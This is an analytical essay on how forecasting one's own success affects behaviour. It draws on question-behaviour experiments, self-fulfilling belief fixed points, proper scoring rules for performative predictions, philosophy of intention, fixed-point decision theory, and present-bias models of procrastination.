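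A much larger experiment makes it unlikely that this was just bad luck. In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) randomly divided 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania into groups before the 2008 presidential primary. Most received no call. Callers reminded one group about the election and their duty to vote. They gave a second group the same reminder and asked whether they intended to vote. A third group received the reminder, that question and three more: when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just beforehand.

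The callers reached only about a quarter of the people they were meant to reach, and the researchers adjusted for this. Among people who took the call, the reminder alone made no difference. Adding the question about intention raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points compared with no call, and adding the questions about a plan raised it by 4.1. The margin of error on the 2.0 runs from about −1 to 5. So asking may do nothing, or it may do something that a campaign would pay for, but an effect like the 24 points in Ohio is out of the question for these voters. (The experiment was not precise enough to show how much of the 4.1 came from the planning questions.)

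The marketing researcher Eric Spangenberg was more confident. In a UC Irvine press release, *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), he recommended that campaigns start asking people whether they will vote. He argued that a question moves people towards a social norm more than a reminder or encouragement does. The Pennsylvania callers made almost exactly that comparison. Turnout was about two percentage points higher among people who heard the question than among those who heard only the reminder, but the difference could be due to chance.

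### The average effect of asking

Voting may be hard to influence this way, because campaigns and news reports already remind people about it constantly. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, reviewed published and unpublished research on various actions and judged the effect moderate. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants and found a smaller average effect, d = 0.24. For comparison, experiments that deliberately strengthened people's intentions had an average effect on behaviour of d = 0.36 in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis.

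Even 0.24 is probably too high. The collection contained too many small studies with large effects, as one would expect if researchers had left small studies with weak effects unpublished. A standard correction that estimates the missing results and adds them to the data added 18 results and lowered the average to 0.15, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.21.

Correcting for this bias removes more than a third of the effect, so Wood and colleagues seem to understate it when they call it modest. The correction is also only a guess at what is missing, because they collected only published studies. Their search ended in March 2013, before many psychologists had begun to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

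For an action that a person has a 30% chance of doing, an effect of 0.24 would raise the chance to about 40%, and an effect of 0.15 would raise it to about 36%. The average also conceals large differences between studies:

| Kind of study | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Asked for a prediction | 0.29 |
| Asked only about intentions | 0.12 |
| Measured behaviour in a laboratory | 0.38 |
| Measured behaviour in the field | 0.17 |
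| Used students | 0.31 |
| Used people other than students | 0.12 |
| Concerned health | 0.29 |
| Concerned helping others | 0.19 |
| Concerned risky or undesirable behaviour | −0.05 |

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the categories overlap. Prediction questions appear to have larger effects than intention questions, but this may be partly because every study that asked only about intentions took place in the field, and most of them measured behaviour long after the question, when effects are smaller anyway. In the laboratory, 91% of studies measured behaviour immediately, compared with 4% in the field.

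When Wood and colleagues analysed the differences between studies together, the type of question no longer mattered. The effect was still larger for students and for socially desirable, low-risk behaviour. It was medium-sized for the easiest actions and small for all others. But the full set of differences explained none of the variation between studies, so it is not a reliable guide to where a question will work.

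The finding about desirable behaviour has some independent support. Sprott, Spangenberg and Fisher's *The Importance of Normative Beliefs to the Self-Prophecy Effect* reports two experiments in which making a prediction was most effective when people had strong beliefs about what they ought to do. Some individual studies found that asking people about risky behaviour such as drug use made them do more of it, but the average effect on risky behaviour was close to zero.

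The writer should probably expect a smaller effect than average, because she is not a student and her task is hard and will take most of a week. If her editor also asked about the article in the other ten weeks, as he presumably did, her 30% already includes any effect of his question.

### Why a question might change conduct

Sherman thought that people who predict whether they will do something imagine themselves doing it and connect it with reasons for doing it, which makes the action easier later. Other psychologists have added that people may mistake the ease of imagining an action for a sign that they are likely to do it. If they then act on that impression, their belief that they are likely to act helps cause the action.

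According to the main rival explanations, the effect comes from being asked the question, and the belief may not contribute. The question might simply remind people of their attitudes. A student who thinks voting matters will then have that thought fresh in her mind on election day, while one who thinks it is a waste of time may become less likely to go. Some studies have found that asking people about a behaviour makes those who dislike it less likely to do it.

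Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. Someone who has just said that she will vote, because she thinks she should, may remember the elections she missed. She can relieve the discomfort by voting this time. After the Seattle experiments, Greenwald and colleagues suggested a version in which people first predict whatever makes them look good, then perhaps recall the prediction when the time comes to act and use it as a guide.

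None of these explanations is well supported. In some studies people called their attitudes to mind more quickly after answering a question, but in others they did not. Some effects also lasted up to a year, longer than one questionnaire should keep an attitude easy to recall. In support of dissonance, one team weakened the effect with a self-affirmation exercise, which is known to reduce dissonance. But another team found that people who care a lot about being consistent responded no more than anyone else, although they should feel the most discomfort.

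Wood and colleagues tried to compare the explanations across all 116 tests. They rated how favourable participants' attitudes were likely to be in each study and how uncomfortable a broken prediction would make them. They also rated how well the wording of the question matched the likely attitude, as a stand-in for how easily people could imagine the action. Studies with higher discomfort ratings did not show larger effects. Studies where the action was rated easier to imagine showed smaller effects, the opposite of what we would expect if ease of imagining explained the effect. Studies with more favourable attitudes showed slightly larger effects if most people had answered the question, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between the studies.

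These tests are weak, since the raters were guessing how strangers felt in other people's experiments. Even so, they don't support the idea that people act because the question raised their opinion of their own chances. Embarrassment in front of the researcher doesn't seem to explain the effect either, because the effect was about the same size when people answered a person (0.22) as when they answered on paper or a screen (0.24).

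Rogers and Aida, in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote*, found that a large fraction of people who say they will not vote do vote. If a forecast of success works like a promise, a forecast of failure might work like permission to fail. Saying no may have discouraged some of these people a little, but it plainly did not determine whether they voted.

### Whether a higher forecast does more

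All 32 students in Ohio who made a prediction about voting said they would vote, so the experiment can't show whether saying yes had more effect on them than saying no would have. To find out, researchers have to change what people predict.

In *Finishing on Time* (2010), Buehler, Peetz and Griffin used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to whatever value they start from, to lead some people to predict earlier finishing times than others. People who predicted an earlier time started earlier, but the predictions had less effect on when they finished. Predicting an earlier time led people to finish earlier mainly in tasks they could do in one sitting. In longer projects, other demands come up between sessions and weaken the prediction's effect.

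It seems plausible that a writer who predicts she will finish a piece on Wednesday would open the file on Monday morning instead of Tuesday. If a source then fails to call back and another job turns up, she may miss Wednesday and finish at nearly the same time as she would have without the forecast, even though it made her start earlier.

The effect should also depend on what she is optimistic about. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' economic model, a person who underestimates how many hours a job needs will do too little on the first day. Expecting the article to take only five hours gives her a reason to wait, while expecting to finish it on Wednesday gives her a reason to begin. Both forecasts are optimistic, so it is a mistake to ask whether optimism in general makes people work harder.

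A hopeful forecast also differs from a pleasant daydream. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking about the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) compared people's expectations (how likely they judged a desired outcome to be) with their fantasies (how positive their thoughts and images of it were). The researchers followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students waiting to take an exam and patients having a hip replaced, for periods ranging from weeks to two years.

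People who thought success more likely generally put in more effort and did better, whereas people with more positive fantasies put in less effort and did worse. For example, the graduates with the most positive fantasies about finding a job sent fewer applications and received fewer offers.

Nobody assigned these expectations at random, so the first result is weak evidence that expecting success helps. A graduate with excellent references has good reason to expect a job, and is more likely to get one whatever she expects. The result for fantasies is harder to explain by good prospects, which would probably make fantasies happier too, because the happy fantasies went with worse outcomes. Perhaps enjoying success in imagination removes some of the urge to work for it. That idea is part of the reasoning behind mental contrasting, Oettingen's technique of imagining success and then the obstacles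 to it. Our writer could make either mistake without the other. For example, she might put her chances at a realistic 30% and still spend Monday morning picturing her name on the page.

### When people try to be accurate

In *Counteracting Obstacles with Optimistic Predictions* (2010), Zhang and Fishbach came closest to testing whether accuracy can hinder success. They started from the idea that people act to protect a goal when they see a threat to it, and proposed that making an optimistic forecast is one way to do this, which they called counteractive optimism.

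In five studies, Zhang and Fishbach found that people who expected large obstacles predicted better performance, more time spent on their goals and lower risks to their health than people who expected small ones. Expecting more obstacles should ordinarily make success seem less likely. The optimistic forecasts motivated people to make more effort. But when the researchers stressed that forecasts should be accurate, people who expected large obstacles made less optimistic forecasts than those who expected small ones, and their pursuit of the goal suffered.

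Suppose the writer learns on Monday that her main source is away until Thursday. If Zhang and Fishbach are right, she may become more certain that she will finish and start calling other people. But suppose her editor, who has a page to fill, asks her for an honest estimate. She thinks about the missing source, says 20%, and makes fewer calls. The editor gets a more useful answer, but asking for it has made the article less likely to arrive.

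The emphasis on accuracy changed both people's forecasts and what they did, but the change in their forecasts may not have caused the change in their behavior. Asking someone to be accurate also shifts her attention from planning what to do next to weighing her chances. She might work less hard for that reason, whatever she predicted. The result therefore does not by itself show that an accurate belief harmed anyone's goals.

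It is also doubtful that the optimistic answers were forecasts. Buehler's students were just as hopeful when they knew somebody would check their predictions, which suggests that they were already trying to be accurate. Zhang and Fishbach's participants, by contrast, gave very different answers once accuracy mattered, as people would if they had at first been naming a target. Losing an ambitious target could easily make someone work less hard, even if knowing her real chances would have done her no harm.

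Other research gives counteractive optimism only mixed support. In the Ontario studies, people who foresaw larger obstacles gave lower forecasts, although counteractive optimism predicts higher ones. Perhaps people become more optimistic only when they can act on the obstacle immediately, and someone asked about the next three months does not need to motivate herself yet.

MacDonald's anagram experiments bear more directly on the claim about accuracy. Offering a prize for accuracy slowed people down in the first experiment, much as Zhang and Fishbach would expect, but not in the second.

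All five studies of counteractive optimism come from the same two researchers, and their result on accuracy needs an independent test with a large sample and an analysis fixed in advance. The voting experiments are a reason for caution, since an effect of 24 percentage points among 60 students shrank to about two among Pennsylvania's voters. It would also be useful to know how accurate the optimistic forecasts turned out to be. If they made people perform better, they may have been less mistaken than they looked, and how much less depends on how strongly belief affected conduct.

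A better experiment would give all participants the same ambitious target, then ask each for a separate forecast, stressing accuracy to only half of them. If those people worked just as hard as the rest, then Zhang and Fishbach's participants probably lost effort because they gave up an ambitious target. If they worked less hard despite having the target, trying to be accurate would be the more likely cause.

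## What accuracy means when the belief affects the act

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, William James imagines himself stuck in the Alps, where the only way out is a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it, but whichever outcome he expects will come true. Confidence would steady his feet and get him across, while fear would make him hesitate until he was exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

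The climber's chance of landing depends on what he believes about it, so he can't work out the chance first and then believe it, as someone forecasting rain can. The writer may have the same problem to a lesser degree if her confidence affects how she works.

A response function, f(p), gives the chance that a person will do something if she believes with probability p that she will. If her belief makes no difference, f is flat, so her chance might be 0.3, for example, whatever she believes. If her belief does make a difference, it is calibrated only if it is still right after it has had its effect, which means that f(p) = p. A value of p that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. On a graph of f, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

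If f is continuous, there is always at least one calibrated belief, because the curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it and so must meet it somewhere. If the curve jumps, there may be none. For example, a contrary writer might finish only if she thinks her chance is below one half. She is then certain to finish if she believes 0.4 and certain to fail if she believes 0.6, so no belief about Friday is calibrated.

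This function concerns what she believes, which may have a different effect from what she says. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) makes a similar distinction with the example of a scientist who predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear. Editors report the prediction because they think readers will find it interesting, and their stories make it come true, although none of them had any view on whether it was correct. Similarly, if the writer tells her editor that she'll finish and then works late to avoid embarrassment, her statement is what made her work late. It might have done so even if she privately put her chances of finishing at 30%.

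### When confidence helps steadily

Suppose that a writer who believes she will finish with probability p has an actual chance of finishing of f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Her chance rises from 20% if she is certain she will fail to 80% if she is certain she will succeed. Her belief is accurate only at the fixed point, p = 0.5. If she believes 0.9, her chance of finishing is 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74. She is overconfident by 16 percentage points, but 24 points more likely to finish than if her belief were accurate.

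Correcting the overconfidence would remove that advantage. Suppose she keeps good records, notices that she finishes 74% of the time and lowers her belief to match. Her chance of finishing then falls to 0.64. If she keeps making this reasonable correction, her chance falls to 0.59, then to 0.55, and so on towards 0.5.

The calibrated belief gets the worst average Brier score in this case. When q, her true chance, was fixed, p = q minimised her average score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Here q is 0.2 + 0.6p, so her average score is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest, and therefore worst, at the calibrated belief, p = 0.5.

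| Belief | Chance of finishing | Added by miscalibration | Uncertainty in the outcome | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If she puts her chance of finishing at 0.5, she is perfectly calibrated, but the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If she is certain of success or certain of failure, she is a little miscalibrated, but Friday's outcome is easier to predict, so her Brier score is better (lower) overall. The score is the same for both kinds of certainty, though she finishes four times as often when she is certain of success. A low Brier score therefore doesn't show that she is well calibrated here, and neither a low score nor good calibration shows that she is likely to finish the article.

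The response function also changes what the writer can learn from her record. She presumably expected to meet most of the last ten deadlines. If she was about 90% sure each time, her three successes are an estimate of f(0.9), and they don't show what would have happened if she had been less sure. (They do suggest that her curve isn't 0.2 + 0.6p, since she would then have met about seven.)

Suppose confidence helps her only slightly, so that when she believes her chance is p, it is actually f(p) = 0.12 + 0.2p. This fits her record, because f(0.9) = 0.3. But if she lowers her belief to 0.3, her chance falls to 0.18, and the only calibrated belief is 0.15. If confidence instead makes her try less hard, the calibrated belief is above 0.3. So 30% is the right forecast only if her chance stays at 30% when she believes it. The experiments on whether forecasts change conduct don't come close to measuring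 this relationship for any one person, so she can't use them to find her own calibrated belief.

### When confidence decides the outcome

James's climber needs a different curve, on which doubt leads to failure and confidence leads to success. One such curve is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. A belief of 0.2 gives a chance of success of about 0.10, and a belief of 0.8 gives about 0.90. The fixed points satisfy 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, 0.5 and 1.

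All three beliefs are calibrated, so calibration doesn't settle what she should believe. If she wants to finish, she does best to be certain that she will. This belief isn't overconfident, because she does finish. Wanting an outcome usually distorts a forecast, but here it can help her choose among forecasts that would be equally correct.

Getting to that belief is harder. If she starts at 0.6 and keeps adjusting her belief to her results, it rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short online post, describes this kind of spiral. People who think they are competent believe they can improve, so they try and become more competent, while those who think they are incompetent may see no point in trying.

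The exact certainties come from the formula, whereas a real writer could always catch flu. A more realistic curve might cross the diagonal at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.85, but she would face the same kind of choice.

### When confidence breeds complacency

Now suppose f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the writer is 90% sure of finishing, she takes Tuesday off, and her chance of finishing is 0.36. If she believes she has a 10% chance, she panics and starts at once, and her chance is 0.84. The only fixed point is 0.5625. She would be most likely to finish if she were certain she would fail, but that belief would be hard to keep if she finished nine weeks in ten.

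Harel discusses a standard example of a self-defeating forecast, from a 1963 paper by Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant something else, so the glut never happens. A forecaster who knew how farmers would respond might look for a milder forecast that would still be right after they heard it. Such a forecast would be a fixed point.

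Our writer could find her calibrated belief by trial and error, correcting her last mistake each time. Starting from 0.9, her belief would move to 0.36, 0.68, 0.49, 0.61 and 0.54, with smaller swings each time. If each extra point of confidence lowered her chance by more than a point, the swings would grow. A calibrated belief would still exist, but she wouldn't reach it this way.

| Effect of confidence | Calibrated beliefs | Beliefs with the best average Brier score | Belief that makes finishing most likely |
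|---|---|---|---|
| Helps steadily | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Decides the outcome | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Breeds complacency | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0 |

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Suppose the editor offers the writer a bonus for low Brier scores, hoping for honest forecasts. If her chance of success rises steadily with her confidence, she can earn the largest bonus by convincing herself that she has no chance and doing little work.

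*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this problem with an expert whose predictions influence what happens. It shows that scoring rules that normally reward honesty can give the expert a reason to manipulate the outcome, and it constructs a simple class of rules that removes that reason.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes after making it. If there are only two possible outcomes and the report has limited influence on them, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. An editor could therefore use such a rule to score a forecast of whether an article will arrive by Friday, but not a forecast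 of whether it will arrive on Thursday, on Friday or the week after.

They also consider changing what counts as the best report. One alternative is performative stability, which requires that no other number would score better given the chance that the forecast has produced. If the writer believes 1 and therefore has a 0.8 chance, 0.8 would score better, so her belief isn't stable. Only fixed points pass this test. But the editor would need her to apply the test to herself, because a bonus based on results still pays more for extreme beliefs.

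### Whether a belief gets credit for making itself true

Philosophers have had a similar argument about rational belief. Some hold that accuracy is the only fundamental good a belief can have, and that rational beliefs are those one can expect to be accurate. In 2013 Hilary Greaves tested this view on cases in which a belief affects its own accuracy. In one case, Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed.

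For Bob, f(p) = p, so every belief is calibrated. His average Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if he believes 0.5 and zero if he is certain either way. If he cared only about accuracy, he would want to be certain but would have no reason to prefer being certain of landing to being certain of falling.

Leap may not worry anyone who thinks rationality is about accuracy, because Bob's evidence doesn't favour any belief over the others. In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen looks for cases where the evidence does favour one belief. In one, a basketball player, Markelle, has about a 30% chance of making a shot. Optimism would barely improve her chances, but whenever she is sure she'll miss, she changes her technique and does miss.

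Both 0.3 and 0 are calibrated beliefs for Markelle. If she believes 0.3, her average score is 0.21, and if she is certain she will miss, it is 0. So if she ought to hold whichever belief would be most accurate once she held it, she ought to be certain that she will miss. Marxen finds this absurd, because her evidence doesn't support certainty. He thinks such cases are common. For example, if someone unsure whether he'll procrastinate over a paper became sure that he would, he might decide to enjoy himself now and so procrastinate.

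Marxen's main example is less convincing. Sony has to do unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. He'll do it unless he becomes very pessimistic, and his history suggests a 50% chance that he will. Marxen concludes that Sony should be 50% confident of doing badly. But if Sony stays only 50% confident of doing badly, he isn't very pessimistic, so he'll do the preparation and the course will go well. The 50% forecast makes sense before he knows what mood he'll be in, but it would be far too gloomy if he held it throughout.

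Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the link between rationality and accuracy by separating the act of adopting a belief from the state of holding it. We judge acts by what they cause and beliefs by how well they fit the world. In Anscombe's story, a detective follows a man with a shopping list and writes down what he buys. If she writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Konek and Levinstein add that if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is good because it is now true, and having caused the light doesn't make it any better.

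On their view, Markelle should compare beliefs by how well they fit the shot she currently expects to take. If she is 30% confident, she expects a belief of 0 to score 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 she expects for her current belief, so she has no reason to change her mind.

Marxen objects that Konek and Levinstein also say rational norms are good means to accuracy, and it would be strange for such norms to ignore how adopting a belief affects its accuracy. His analogy is a car dealer choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market price. The new car will lose value once the dealer buys it, so he should prefer the used one, even though he values either car for its price and not for how it came to have that price.

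Two other replies are available:

- Richard Pettigrew accepts that one should sometimes believe against the evidence in such cases. He thinks this seems wrong because people rely on a rule of thumb, that beliefs should fit the evidence, which fails only in bizarre situations. This is less persuasive if Marxen is right that the situations are ordinary.
- James Joyce says that a more accurate belief can rule out a less accurate one only if it would still look best to someone who held it. This helps when confidence steadily improves the writer's chances. Certainty of finishing would give her a 0.8 chance, so once she was certain, 0.8 would look better than 1, and certainty can't rule out 0.5. It doesn't help Markelle, because if she became certain of missing, she would miss, and her certainty would look perfect.

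Konek and Levinstein's reply seems the best of these for Markelle, who already has a well-supported belief to judge the others by. It helps Bob and James's climber less. Whatever Bob believes about his jump will look better to him than any other belief, so he still needs a way to choose which belief to start with.

### Epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman thinks that people are often in Bob's position, and that deciding what to do is choosing what to believe. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, he takes an intention to be a belief that makes itself true. The person must also hold it because she wants it to come true, and the belief must represent itself as working this way. Requiring the wish excludes cases such as an insomniac who lies awake because he expects to, but doesn't intend to.

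This theory holds that intentions are beliefs, which would explain why people rely on their intentions when they plan with others and why they try to keep those intentions consistent. Both are puzzling on Bratman's theory, which allows people to intend what they don't believe they'll do.

In *Free Will XV*, Holton describes the freedom this gives people. Someone with self-fulfilling beliefs may be able to affirm any one of several conflicting statements and be right whichever she chooses. At nine on Tuesday the writer can think "I'll open the file now" or "I'll go for a walk now", and she will do whichever she thinks. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. It requires no gap in the laws of nature, because even if physics settles which thought she will have, the other would also have been right if she had thought it.

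According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, some philosophers use such accounts to explain why people would feel free even if they weren't, and others use them to describe a kind of freedom that people could have in a deterministic world. Both uses have the advantage of appealing only to ordinary beliefs, which are less mysterious than free will.

How much of this freedom the writer has depends on her response function. She has nearly complete freedom when the act is opening a file. But if she was 90% sure of meeting each of her last ten deadlines and met three, she can't simply choose to think "I'll finish by Friday" and be right. Many of the things people forecast are like this because they take days and depend on other people.

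Some philosophers deny that we may form a belief without evidence just because holding it would make it true. The writer knows that if she believed she'll finish, her belief would be true. But that isn't evidence that she'll finish, since the opposite belief would also be true if she held it. One reply is that she gets the evidence by forming the belief, because having made up her mind is good evidence about what she'll do. That justifies her in keeping the belief, but it doesn't explain what justified her in forming it. Velleman could answer that forming it was a decision, so she needed reasons to act, not evidence.

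Hieronymi's distinction between predicting and deciding raises a different difficulty. A player who predicts that she'll lose a match and a player who decides to throw it have, in a sense, the same view of the future. Suppose the first player's prediction makes her nervous, and she loses because of her nerves. Her belief made itself true, as an intention would. Velleman can normally reply that she didn't want to lose. But suppose she has secretly bet against herself, is glad to be pessimistic, and knows how her pessimism will affect her game. She seems to meet all of his conditions, yet she misses her shots because her hands are shaking, and it is at least odd to say that she misses them on purpose.

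### Choosing between fixed points

Abram Demski's *FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory") is an attempt to build a whole theory of decision from these ideas, most of which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. In standard decision theory, a person starts with probabilities and uses them to choose an action. In FixDT, she starts with a view about how the world would respond to each set of probabilities she might have, and chooses between them according to two rules:

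- The epistemic constraint is that she may hold only beliefs that are fixed points.
- The instrumental constraint is that, out of those, she should hold whichever has the best expected results.

If confidence decides whether the writer finishes, she should be certain that she will. If confidence only raises her chances steadily, she has to put her chance of finishing at 0.5, because no other belief would be accurate. If confidence makes her complacent, the only accurate belief is 0.56.

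When confidence helps steadily, believing 0.9 would raise her chance of finishing from 50% to 74%, so one might ask why she should obey the epistemic constraint. The usual answer is that she can't choose 0.9 for this reason and still believe it. Knowing that it leads to a 74% chance, she would really believe 0.74, which leads to 0.64, and so on down to 0.5. This seems right for someone who knows her own response function and keeps it in mind. But people forget, and many don't know that their confidence is helping them, so a person could stay at 0.9 by luck, though she couldn't get there by reasoning that it would improve her chances.

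Demski then suggests that the theory doesn't need actions. A robot's motor could be set to switch on when the robot's belief that the motor will switch on is above 0.75. "The motor will run" and "the motor won't run" would then both be self-fulfilling beliefs, and the robot would turn the motor on by choosing the first. In the same way, Demski's fingers type what he expects them to, and a general's troops go where the general expects them to. The robot wouldn't need a list of possible actions, because its actions would be the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs.

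This is close to Velleman's view of intention, and weakness of will is a problem for it. *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that people who could predict themselves well enough would never act against their own better judgement. Commenters on the post disagreed. One pointed out that someone can know exactly what she'll do and still wish she would do something else. Another described a person as two agents who share a skull, one of whom makes plans and writes blog posts while the other likes lying in bed. The planner may predict this correctly, but "that still doesn't stop it happening."

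The commenters seem to be right. A sophisticated agent with present bias foresees on Monday that she won't write on Thursday, and she doesn't. Her belief is a fixed point, and she may have no better fixed point to choose. The post's author replied that an ideal agent would make the best decision, so predicting that decision would also lead to the best one. That is true, but it assumes an agent without present bias.

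### Learning what one controls

Demski himself is pessimistic about FixDT for another reason. The robot has to find out which parts of the world respond to its beliefs. It can't do this just by trying out beliefs and seeing what chances they produce, because it observes only whether the motor ran.

He gives an example in which a false theory survives forever. In the writer's case, suppose that confidence really does decide whether she finishes, so certain success and certain failure are both fixed points. But she also takes seriously a gloomier theory, on which her chance of finishing is always half of what she believes it to be. If she gives that theory enough weight, certain success no longer looks like a fixed point to her, and she settles on certain failure. She then fails every week, as both theories predicted, so her failures are no evidence against the gloomier one, and she never finds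 out what would have happened if she had been confident.

Whether she can learn about a fixed point also depends on what happens near it. A fixed point is attracting if beliefs near it produce chances that are closer to it, and repelling if they produce chances that are further away. When confidence decides the outcome, 0 and 1 are attracting and 0.5 is repelling, so her belief moved away from 0.5 in both directions. Near an attracting point, results will tend to support any theory that moves her belief towards that point. Near a repelling point, results will tend to count against theories that move her belief towards it, even though it is a real fixed point.

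This wouldn't matter much if good outcomes were always attracting, but they needn't be. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week. People respond to the forecasts, and each week there are about 5% more runs than the network predicted. Its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts to match, and the number of runs keeps rising. A forecast of no runs would also have been correct, but they move away from it. (He considers fixing this with an idea from active inference, a theory in which expectations lean towards success, but finds the result unsatisfying.)

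A long comment on the post accepts the limit and gives a model in which learning works. An agent watches two switches, each of which can go up or down. It controls one of them, and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If it believes with probability x that the switch it controls will go up, the chance that it does is

½ + ½∛(2x − 1).

On this curve, 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points and 0.5 is a repelling one. At first the agent thinks it is equally likely to control the left switch or the right, so it averages this curve with a constant 0.5. The average has fixed points at about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68. If the agent wants the left switch to go up, it believes this will happen with probability 0.68. The switch then goes up about 85% of the time if the agent controls it and about 50% if it doesn't, so the agent can soon tell which switch it controls. As it becomes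 surer that it controls the left switch, the highest fixed point rises towards 1, and the agent gains full control.

If the formula used a cube instead of a cube root, 0 and 1 would be repelling. As long as the agent had any doubt about which switch it controlled, its only fixed point would be 0.5, so it would have nothing to choose and no way to learn. The commenter didn't see why being limited to attracting points was so bad. This is a fair response for switches, and for small actions like opening a file, where a person's beliefs and movements have had years to adjust to each other, but it doesn't solve the news network's problem.

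Other commenters thought the problem was no worse than ordinary ignorance. They argued that if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would create utopia, you'd never find that out either, and nobody counts this against a theory of decision. Demski agreed that the cases were similar, and said the problem counts against FixDT only in the sense that we'd be happier if the theory didn't have it.

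One of them also suggested a way to find repelling points. If results push the agent's beliefs outwards all around some region, there must be a repelling point inside it, and the agent can look for it by moving its beliefs in the opposite direction. Demski doubted that anything would reliably reward a theory for identifying the point exactly, and they didn't settle the matter. Even if the method works in principle, it would be slow. When confidence decides the outcome, a writer who believes her chance of success is 0.55 has an actual chance of about 0.575. She would need to hold that belief for about 1,600 Fridays, or thirty years, to be reasonably sure that the difference was real.

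## When accurate foresight helps and when it hurts

A sophisticated agent with present bias knows on Monday that she won't feel like writing on Thursday. Knowing this can change what she does before Thursday, though it doesn't make Thursday's work more attractive. Economists have used small models to work out when this change in behavior leaves her better off, and the answer depends largely on whether the unpleasant part of a task comes first or last.

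In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) consider a person who has to do something exactly once in the next four weeks. Each week she either does it or waits, and she can't commit to doing it in a particular later week. She gives anything that happens in a later week half the weight she would give it now. If she is naive, she expects to weigh all weeks equally from next week on, whereas if she is sophisticated, she knows she will be just as biased then.

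### A chore

A woman has to write a report for work, and writing it means missing that Saturday's film. The local cinema is showing a mediocre film in week 1, a good one in week 2, a great one in week 3 and the best in week 4, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Her reward at work comes later and is the same whichever week she writes the report. Without present bias, she would write it in week 1.

In week 1, the naive person compares a loss of 3 from missing that day's film with a loss of 5 next week, which she counts at half, or 2.5. She goes to the film and plans to write next Saturday. But in week 2 the loss of 5 is immediate, and the loss of 8 in week 3 counts as 4, so she waits again. In week 3 she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits again. She ends up writing in week 4 and missing the best film, though in week 1 she planned to write in week 2.

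The sophisticated person works backwards from the last week:

- In week 4 she has to write the report if she hasn't already.
- In week 3 she would compare 8 with 6.5, as the naive person does, and would wait.
- In week 2 she therefore knows that waiting means writing in week 4. She compares 5 with 6.5, and writes.
- In week 1 she knows that she'll write in week 2 if she waits. She compares 3 with 2.5, and waits.

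She writes the report in week 2, at a cost of 5. In week 2, both people would like to leave it until week 3, but only the naive one expects to write it then.

### A treat

Now suppose the person has a coupon for one free film in the next four weeks and can't afford any others. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, and she enjoys them as soon as she uses the coupon. Without present bias she would wait for the best one.

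The naive person expects to wait for the best film too. In week 1 she compares 3 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits. In week 2 she compares 5 with 6.5 and waits again. In week 3 she prefers 8 now to 6.5, so she sees the great film and misses the best one.

The sophisticated person knows that in week 3 she would give in and see the great film. In week 2, waiting for that film would count as only 4, so she would rather see the good film for 5. She foresees this too, so in week 1 waiting would get her only the good film, which counts as 2.5, and she uses her coupon on the mediocre film for 3.

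| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chore | Week 1, costs 3 | Week 4, costs 13 | Week 2, costs 5 |
| Treat | Week 4, worth 13 | Week 3, worth 8 | Week 1, worth 3 |

The sophisticated person's forecasts about the coupon are all correct, yet they leave her 5 units worse off than the naive person. She loses out even by her own preferences in week 1, when she would rather see the great film in week 3, which counts as 4, than the mediocre one today. She can't have it because she knows that she wouldn't hold out in week 2. If a friend would keep the coupon until week 4, she would hand it over.

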